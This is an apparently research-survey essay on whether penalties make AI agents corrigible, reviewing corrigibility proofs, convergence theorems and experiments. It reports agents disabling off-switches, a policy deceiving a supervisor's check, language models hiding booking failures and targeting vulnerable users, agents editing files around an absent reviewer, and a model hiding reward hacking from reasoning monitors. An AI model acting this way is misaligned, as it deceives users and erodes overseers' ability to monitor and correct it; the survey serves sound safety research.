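In the discussion *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, a reader suggested that the result might apply to all MDPs, and the reply was that the proof covers only this one. Readers also debated the argument in terms of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM), which describe consistent choices between uncertain outcomes. Other commenters objected that an outcome need not be a final state, because an agent can have consistent preferences over whole histories, including how it treated people along the way.

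Turner had considered one reward of this kind, which penalizes the agent for disabling the correction mechanism but values each place equally with or without a correction. He thought it would help but called it a "hacky prohibition" and not a deep solution. One commenter replied that his argument shows why such prohibitions may be necessary, since people who want a corrigible agent care about its methods as well as where it ends up. That seems right, and it matches the manipulate-and-recover cycle, where a penalty on each act worked and a penalty on the final difference did not. Turner's penalty has the same weakness as the penalty on each act, because somebody has to recognize every way of disabling the mechanism, including talking people out of using it.

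Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid that list. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request before it can reach its target. Pressing a button elsewhere prevents such requests. If the designer penalizes refusing a request, the agent's best strategy is to press the button first. If the designer rewards accepting one, the agent's best strategy is to go back and trigger requests on purpose.

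Hudson's construction first gives the agent a free way to refuse any request, so that it never has a reason to pay for another way, such as the detour to the button. It then scores each action by

expected return under the original goal if the agent refuses requests + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small bonus. Only the score for the current action counts, so the agent doesn't plan to protect its later scores. Suppose that, with refusal, the direct route is worth 9 and the detour is worth 8. With δ = 0.1, the direct route scores 9 if the agent refuses requests and 9.1 if it accepts them, while the detour scores at most 8.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts any request. It gains nothing by provoking one, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives.

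This fits Turner's argument, since the reward depends on the agent's choice and not on the final state. Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, provided that actions have the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. Until the first request arrives, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the change.

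In a small grid world, crossing a certain tile produced a shutdown request about 90% of the time, and agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs. Agents that could not refuse requests pressed a button that blocks legitimate ones in 62% to 80% of runs. In another grid world, the agent received requests to change its goal when it picked certain fruit. When accepting these requests earned a large reward, the agent passed over other fruit nearby to provoke them. When Hudson gave language models the transformed goal in their instructions, the models almost stopped disabling a monitor but cheated on coding tests as often as before.

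As the formula predicts, the transformed assistant would still cheat by telling its user the false story, because the story raises the return under the original goal. The risk of correction wouldn't deter it, since its score is calculated as though it would refuse to be corrected. It would stop resisting only after somebody noticed and asked it to change. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before then.

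The construction also gives the agent no strict reason to avoid preventing a request if doing so takes no effort. Hudson recommends making the correction channel take at least a little effort to disrupt. That is feasible for a button, but harder for a person's opinion of the agent, which the agent could improve by adding a reassuring phrase to a message it was already sending.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes honesty an explicit part of the objective. The agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact as measured by a version of AUP, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower priority can't make up for a loss on a higher one. This is possible because the task reward is limited, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. A truthfulness score could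 deter an assistant from telling the false story about lost files, but it would not by itself deter the assistant from frightening its user with carefully chosen facts.

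## Whether learning arrives at the restrained policy

Even if the penalty weight λ is above the deterrence threshold, so that restraint scores best, the agent still has to learn this from rewards and penalties, usually by trying things. Researchers have proved that several standard algorithms eventually reach the best policy, but some of the conditions these proofs require defeat the purpose of a penalty.

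### What the convergence theorems require

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted score the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. After each step, the algorithm adjusts one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (score + γ × highest Q in the next state)

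Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a general version of the classic convergence theorem. The entries approach their true values with probability 1 if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for each entry sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. An estimate can stall before it reaches the true value if the steps shrink too fast, and it keeps fluctuating with random outcomes if they don't shrink.

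The first condition means that the assistant must never entirely stop lying, but it can lie rarely. If it experiments on day t with probability 1/t, choosing at random between honest work and the false story, it tells about five experimental lies in the first 10,000 days. That may be acceptable if the user forgets overnight, but if the user never forgets, the first lie causes all the harm.

A table also has a separate entry for every state, so penalizing a false story about lost files in one state teaches the assistant nothing about telling a false story in another. Neural networks generalize between similar situations and may learn to stop lying after fewer lies, but the theorem covers only tables.

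Imperfect detection makes learning slower. Suppose an overseer catches one lie in ten, and λ is set to 50 to compensate. A lie then scores −2 on average, while honest work scores 1. But each undetected lie scores 3, so an assistant that chooses whatever has scored highest so far keeps lying until the overseer catches it, which takes ten lies on average.

Policy gradient methods, which are standard in modern reinforcement learning, adjust the policy directly. In the "softmax" version, each action has a preference number, and actions with higher numbers are more likely. According to Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, each update changes an action's preference in proportion to

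share of time in the state × probability of the action × advantage of the action

where the advantage is how much better the action scores than the policy's average in that state. A penalty therefore works directly only on things the agent already does, in situations that training covers. If the assistant almost never lies in training, the penalty hardly changes its preference for lying.

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) credits Agarwal and others with proving that this method converges to an optimal policy. The proof uses exact averages, not samples, and a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is about 0.000000016 at γ = 0.995. It also assumes that training can start in every state. Mei and colleagues give an example in which training leaves out a state and the policy there never changes, however bad it is.

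The starting policy also matters. Mei and colleagues studied a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for the assistant's scores, after penalties, for honest work, subtle pressure and crude lies. They compared two starting policies that each took the worst action 94% of the time. The first took the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. The second took the best action 1% of the time and the second-best 5%, and it needed more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action.

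The update formula explains the difference. From the worse start, the average reward is 0.149, so the preference for subtle pressure rises in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751 and the preference for honest work in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851. Subtle pressure therefore gains more than four times as fast. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and honest work gains very slowly because it is now rare and its reward is only 0.1 higher. In larger problems the delay can be far longer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves the claim in its title even for exact gradients and a favourable start. An assistant could thus use subtle pressure throughout any realistic training run even though honest work is optimal.

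### Learning about harm by doing it

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful.

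*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds. The agent picks one world at random according to those probabilities, acts for a while in the way that would be best in that world, then updates the probabilities and picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's future score and the best score achievable from its current situation shrinks to zero. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weak, because an agent in a trap where every action is equally bad is already doing as well as it can.

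A stronger result assumes that the world is "recoverable". The definition compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that followed the worst possible policy until step t and then switched to the optimal one. The world is recoverable if the difference in the reward they can expect from then on shrinks to zero as t grows. In a recoverable world with a well-behaved discount function, any agent whose expected gap from the optimal policy shrinks to zero also loses almost nothing per step in the long run, compared with the best policy.

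Recoverability is a very strong assumption when γ is fixed. Suppose the assistant needs two unrewarded steps to calm a frightened user, and a penalty on each lie makes honest work optimal. Measured as a discounted average per step, the future is worth 1 with a calm user and γ² with a frightened one. At γ = 0.9 the difference is 0.19 whether the user is frightened at step 10 or step 10,000, so this world isn't recoverable, even though the repair takes only two steps. The condition is easier to meet if the agent's horizon lengthens over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy may keep losing reward at a steady rate, because it may accept a lasting loss later for a gain now.

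Under the definition, people's losses count only as far as they affect the agent's reward. If the assistant deletes its user's files but can earn as much reward the next day as it could before, the world may well be recoverable, even though the files are gone. Like the average-reward criterion, the theorem permits any finite number of such deletions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more pessimistic result. It covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act almost optimally, whatever situation they are in, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It also assumes that the real world never offers the agent close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent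 eventually has no recognizable way left to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem also applies to the event that the assistant ruins its user.

Suppose the assistant stops telling a certain lie after 1,000 attempts. Everything it has observed, including any past penalties, is also consistent with a world where the 1,001st attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable world can't ignore this possibility, so it has to try again despite those penalties, and the same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one for 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

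Practical agents don't have to meet such a demanding standard, and building one that did would probably be unwise. Cohen and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent, which weighs possibilities by how likely they are, can sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that this action will never give a reward, and trying again isn't worthwhile. An assistant that began with a strong enough belief that lying lowers its reward might likewise never lie, but that belief would have to come from something other than being penalized for lying.

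### Asking instead of trying

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, who could be a person. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that the probability of handing over control shrinks to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it in a simulated 10×10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three agents designed to explore thoroughly, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could still do harm when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

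Mentee is an idealized agent that considers every computable world. Plaut and colleagues prove a comparable result for a learner in an MDP with irreversible effects and infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Both its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking shrink to zero. However, the bound on its total shortfall after T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps the bound averages 0.03 per step for n = 1 but 0.53 for n = 10. Describing a user's state of mind would probably take far more than ten dimensions.

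This approach largely replaces learning from penalties, since the mentor shows the agent what to do before it does harm. It also depends on the mentor's judgment, which is a problem if the mentor is the user the assistant might manipulate.

### Learners that respond differently to the same supervisor

Two algorithms given the same rewards and supervision can learn different policies. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions are changed before they take effect, as when a supervisor overrides a dangerous choice. An agent could learn to avoid such overrides, just as a designer hopes it will learn to avoid penalties.

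In their main example, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3, respectively. Aborting earns −3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with aborting.

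Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every run of a given algorithm led to the same policy. Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Its update assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, and it attributes the −3 to aborting rather than to the attempted exploit. Sarsa instead updates its estimates using a particular next action. "Virtual" Sarsa, which draws that action from the agent's own policy, learned the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa, which uses the action that actually occurred, learned that entering reality led to poor results, so it chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there.

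The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward. It learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, so it passed the supervisor's check and collected the reward of 3. The table gives the average returns under these rules. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8.

| Algorithm | Where it exploits the flaw | Average return | Disables its off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
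|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Tries to everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Tries to everywhere, but chooses simulation | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Only in reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The last two columns come from separate grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable a switch that let a supervisor stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Algorithms that ignored changes to their actions left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those that took the changes into account avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

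None of the four algorithms learned to complete the task honestly in both places. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of them, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. A designer who wants a penalty to deter Q-learning should subtract it from the reward for the harmful action itself, because Q-learning may learn nothing from an override followed by a loss. An evolution strategy will respond to either method, but it may do so by learning to deceive the supervisor.

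### An outer loop can restore a missing incentive

Training often has more than one level. A company may train many copies of a system and keep only the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this outer loop of selection can lead a system to act on an incentive that the inner learner ignores. They studied systems that raise their scores by changing the data they will later receive, for example by making users easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner that would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

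In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should consider only the present reward and defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent gives up present reward to change its own future situation. Agents trained by an ordinary policy gradient method almost always passed.

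The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own learning rule still ignored the future. Agents that happened to cooperate were earning more when population-based training compared them, so it copied them.

The same process could make a penalty on the assistant ineffective. A one-step assistant has no reason to tell the false story to a user who never forgets it, because it gains 1 that day and loses 100. But if an outer loop compares copies by their total reward after 200 days, a copy that lied on the first day is ahead by 100, because it gained 1 every day and was penalized only once. Krueger and colleagues instead compared agents by their reward on the last step of each interval. By that measure, a copy that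 lied early earns 2 and an honest one earns 1, and the earlier penalty isn't counted, however large it was. Designers who rely on short horizons, as MONA does, therefore also need to check how they select among trained models.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of its cooperation followed earlier cooperation and had good results, and its estimates for the two actions stayed close together.

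As a remedy, the researchers rotated agents through copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation to near the original level in most settings. Rotation did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on a weak system could miss it.

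### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

The discussion so far assumes that the trained agent pursues a high score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is usually wrong. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Pressing a button that delivers reward directly played no part in earning that reward, so the robot has no particular reason to press it, even if it understands what the button does. Turner later specified that the post is about model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world.

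Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems. He argues that if they applied to people, learning would eventually force everyone to take addictive drugs, since the reward is so high. But people can refuse, as Byrnes also pointed out, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

On this view, penalties could work better or worse than they would if the assistant simply maximized its score. Training might give the assistant a settled habit of telling the truth. It might then stay honest with a user who never forgets, even at γ = 0.995, where lying would raise its score. But the penalty might instead teach the assistant to avoid certain words, or to lie only when nobody is checking.

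In the discussion under Turner's post, Christiano replied that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Byrnes answered that an agent may first come to care about the task and then, once it understands its situation, avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Finnveden thought this plausible if seeking reward and doing the task favour different actions only in rare cases, such as when the agent could seize control of the reward, but less so if they constantly differ a little. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

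Finnveden's point seems especially serious for manipulation, because any formula for manipulation will probably miss some cases and penalize some honest acts. An assistant that fits its behaviour to the formula will then regularly score slightly higher than one that has learned to avoid actual manipulation, so training will keep favouring the assistant that fits the formula.

Researchers could help distinguish these outcomes by telling the trained assistant that the penalty no longer applies and seeing what it does before any further training. If it starts lying at once, it had been weighing the penalty against the gains from lying. If it stays honest even though it can explain that lying would now raise its score, its restraint probably doesn't depend on the penalty. Researchers could then resume training without the penalty and measure how long the honesty lasts.

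Another test would have the assistant choose between a manipulative message that the penalty formula is known to miss and an honest one that it wrongly penalizes. The assistant should send the honest message if it has learned to avoid manipulation, and the manipulative one if it has learned to avoid the penalty.

Both tests need a comparison with an assistant trained in the same way but without the penalty. If that assistant is just as honest, we can't credit the penalty for the honesty. It would also help to record every penalty incurred in training, since the assistant is unlikely to have learned anything from a penalty it never incurred.

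A capable assistant may recognize such a test and behave well only during it, much as the evolution strategy's policy was honest in the simulation that the supervisor checked. Lying during a test is therefore stronger evidence of how the assistant behaves elsewhere than staying honest is.

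## What happened when trained systems were penalized

Most published experiments compare the harm a system does with and without a penalty, which is simpler than testing whether an agent's restraint would outlast its penalty. The penalty sometimes reduces the harm, but in other cases the harm takes a form that the penalty doesn't detect.

### Fragile patterns in SafeLife

The grid worlds in the first AUP tests had dozens of states and one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue squares or clearing away red dots. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are often fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

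The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. They kept this score out of training because a penalty for disturbing green cells would have made the test trivial.

Without a penalty, agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as they learned to concentrate on the task, and then stopped falling. Wainwright and Eckersley next tried a simple penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got λ back when the cell returned to it. This rule leaves out the discount factor γ that makes such penalties cancel in reward shaping. With γ = 0.97, the value they used, the rule amounts to a penalty of 0.03λ for every step on which a cell differs from its starting value.

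The penalty almost always lowered task performance. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a weight of 1 gave a reasonable compromise, though the agents still did a lot of damage. At larger weights they tended to do nothing. On levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random, the penalty made agents more destructive towards the yellow patterns, because every new cell counted as a departure from the starting state. Using the starting state as the baseline had also led an agent to take the sushi off the conveyor belt. When the agent only had to walk to an exit, even mild penalties almost completely stopped it from getting there and made it no safer.

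### One random goal

AUP did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, where Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal that they did not choose by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could attain, before training on the real task with the AUP penalty.

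The table compares these agents with ones trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes agents with a starting-state penalty like the one in *SafeLife 1.0*.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% of the unpenalized level | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
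| Clear red dots | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but need not be true of learned ones. They suspect that their penalty happened to guide learning as a shaping reward does.

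A heavier penalty didn't make the agent's work cleaner. On the first task in the table, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but the reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1, so the agent did slightly more damage per point earned. At a weight of 5 it stopped moving, and both scores were zero. Adding auxiliary goals, which had helped in the small grid worlds, didn't help here either. With eight goals the reward dropped to 0.2.

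The test was also easy in one respect because the researchers evaluated these agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight. On those levels, AUP roughly halved the side-effect score, from 4.25 to 2.19. When every episode took place on a new level, the version of AUP that kept its reward intact lowered the score only from 5.04 to 3.95. Turner and colleagues add that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

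Language models have since played text versions of the older safety grid worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward. Hidden safety performance did not improve and sometimes got worse, so a stronger learner doesn't automatically learn the part of the objective that the reward leaves out.

### Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

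A model can also learn manipulation from its reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, political questions, and advice on whether to try something harmful. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

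In the booking conversations, user ratings acted as something close to an accidental penalty for reporting errors. Users couldn't see for themselves when the booking tool failed, and they tended to give a bad rating when the model told them. These ratings made error reports rarer but didn't reduce the errors. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to carry on as though it had never tried, and sometimes it asked whether the trip was a good idea in the first place.

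In the therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to use drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice instead. The remaining users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to recognize them from such cues and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

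This kind of targeting is hard to catch. If a model harms exactly that 2%, a reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has about a 13% chance of seeing no harm. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original, and sometimes better.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which helped in some settings and backfired in others:

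- They mixed ordinary safety-training data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- They had another language model judge the conversations and removed the problematic ones before training. This worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation.

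The second result resembles the earlier example of an overseer who notices crude lies more often than subtle pressure. Removing a conversation only withholds its reward, so an accurate penalty, which subtracts reward, might have worked better. But a penalty based on the same judge would have missed whatever the judge missed.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in this study and deliberately made some of them exploitable. They call one setting unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful choices and then rated the model more highly. The study is therefore better evidence that training can produce a model that finds and exploits a vulnerable minority than of how often this happens in real products. They expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, since the cause is the flawed feedback and not the particular algorithm.

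### Favours at the expense of an absent team

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests a harm penalty more directly. Two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob can edit, and the rules require Alice to ask a reviewer, who has stopped responding. Bob often makes the change anyway, although nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing by helping. The researchers call this a favour.

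Some favours break an absent team's software. In one task, Alice needs partner codes to be ten characters long. Bob can lengthen them for every program that uses the same function, which breaks another team's program, or he can add an option that only Alice uses. Every harmful change had a safe alternative like this. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed after it and passed again once it was undone.

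They tested a penalty with one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of 10 tasks in which the obvious change was harmful. The penalty lowered the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. In two other conditions there was no penalty, only automatic reports after something had broken. "Raw" reports listed every file edited in the last round, and "causal" reports identified the code responsible. The reported percentages imply these counts out of 200 tasks:

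| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | No favour | Alice's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 68 | 87 | 45 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 34 | 107 | 59 | 70.5% |
| Raw reports | 42 | 123 | 35 | 83.0% |
| Causal reports | 36 | 138 | 26 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, from 68 to 34. In net terms, 20 of the 34 eliminated were replaced by harmless favours and 14 by no favour at all. Causal reports reduced harmful favours almost as much, to 36, and Bob helped more often than before. He did 138 harmless favours with causal reports, compared with 107 under the penalty. With 200 tasks per condition, the difference in harmful favours between the two methods is too small to be meaningful, but the difference in harmless favours is probably real.

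Choudhury and colleagues compared Bob's behaviour on matching tasks with and without the penalty. With the penalty, Bob sometimes found a safer way to help, as with the optional code length. In another task, Bob made a safe change when there was no penalty. Under the penalty, it told Alice that it had no objection to the same change but didn't make it, and Alice kept asking the absent reviewer. This is a mild version of the passivity that heavy penalties caused in SafeLife.

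The experiment can't isolate the effect of losing points, because the penalty condition also gave the agents repeated feedback about the harm. Since reports alone did about as well, the information may account for most of the effect. The experiment also didn't test learning in the usual sense, because the agents adjusted from one task to the next by reading their own history, with no retraining described. It is unknown whether they would have kept choosing safe changes in a fresh session.

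Other changes had effects as large as the penalty's. In the main experiment, half of the runs with GPT-6 Luna began with two tasks in which the reviewer was still present and rejected a harmful change. In those runs, 25.0% of later favours did harm, compared with 49.7% in runs that began with harmless requests. A rule that agents should edit only what their own task required eliminated all favours, including harmless ones, but left Alice stuck. When the reviewer stayed available throughout, favours disappeared and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. Bob's favours were mostly a way around the missing reviewer, so restoring the reviewer worked better than penalizing the consequences of the favours.

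### Examples of what not to do

A developer can also show a model bad actions and train it to make them less likely, instead of subtracting points. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tests this on small language models that manage a simulated calendar, mailbox and task list. Each tool carries a label for its effect, such as "read" or "destructive". Deleting an event counts as destructive, and so does sending an email, because a sent email can't be taken back. The labels let a program check whether the model asked the user before every destructive action. Before training, the main model failed to ask 94 times on the standard test tasks.

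Kovalenko and Redchych first trained the model to imitate correct behaviour. For the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, task success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. Starting from that model, they compared further training on good examples with three methods that also used bad ones. Two lower the probability of a bad action at the point where it occurs. The third trains the model to make the good action more likely than the bad one.

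None of the three did better than good examples alone on any of the unfamiliar tasks, but targeted good examples changed exactly the behaviour they demonstrated. One plausible reason is that an example of asking before deleting shows the model what to do, whereas discouraging unconfirmed deletions doesn't.

That study trained a model on a fixed set of examples, so it is weak evidence about an agent that is penalized for its own actions as it explores. Li and Shi's penalty on a model's own actions reduced destructive commands, but it was unreliable without some help, such as demonstrations of good behaviour. Both studies therefore suggest that a model needs to learn what it should do instead, as well as what is prohibited.

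The learned caution transferred poorly to new settings. The model tended to associate asking with particular tool names, and it asked much less often in the online shop. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that caution can generalize too broadly. A model trained on public data with many stock refusals learned not to use tools at all. Its accuracy on part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results on the researchers' own tasks still looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals brought the accuracy back to 84.8%.

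### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score. If a penalty for shortcuts depends on the written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

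*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also fell on the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning, fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

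A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who only counted the related terms would have seen a fall of more than half, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

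In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer depend on it, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what scored well.

A year and a half earlier, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same pattern in a deliberate test. Penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to a model's reasoning, and suggested that a separate model could summarize or clean it up before users see it.

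Google has a similar stated policy of avoiding training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks that such policies have so far prevented serious damage from direct training, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure. The experiments with simulated users support that worry. Williams and colleagues did not train on written reasoning, but when they later let their models reason in a private scratchpad, the reasoning was heavily distorted towards justifying whatever had earned good ratings.

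### Penalizing the harm or a sign of it

Some of these experiments penalized the harm or the harmful act, while others penalized something that usually accompanies harm.

| Experiment | What was discouraged | Harm or sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLife, starting-state penalty | Any changed cell | Sign | Less useful work, and new damage near spawners |
| SafeLife, AUP | Changes in the agent's own abilities | Sign | Less harm on all four tasks |
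| Simulated booking | Telling the user about an error | Sign | The model hid its failures |
| Favours between agents | Breaking an absent team's software | Harm | Half as many harmful favours |
| Small tool-using models | The unwanted action | Harmful act | No gain over good examples alone |
| Gemini training run | Written reasoning about shortcuts | Sign | More of the shortcuts went unmentioned |

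The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the failures are similar. In the booking and Gemini cases, the model could easily remove the sign that was penalized and keep the gain, because leaving out a sentence is easier than repairing a booking tool or solving a hard problem honestly. The loan model in the MONA experiments did much the same by conveying nationality through tone.

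AUP's penalty was harder to avoid while still doing harm. Destroying a green pattern in SafeLife usually changes what the agent can achieve, and the agent had no simple way to destroy the pattern while keeping its measured ability constant. A more capable agent might find one, for instance by building a subagent. AUP's success in SafeLife is therefore weak evidence about agents that can plan around the measurement.

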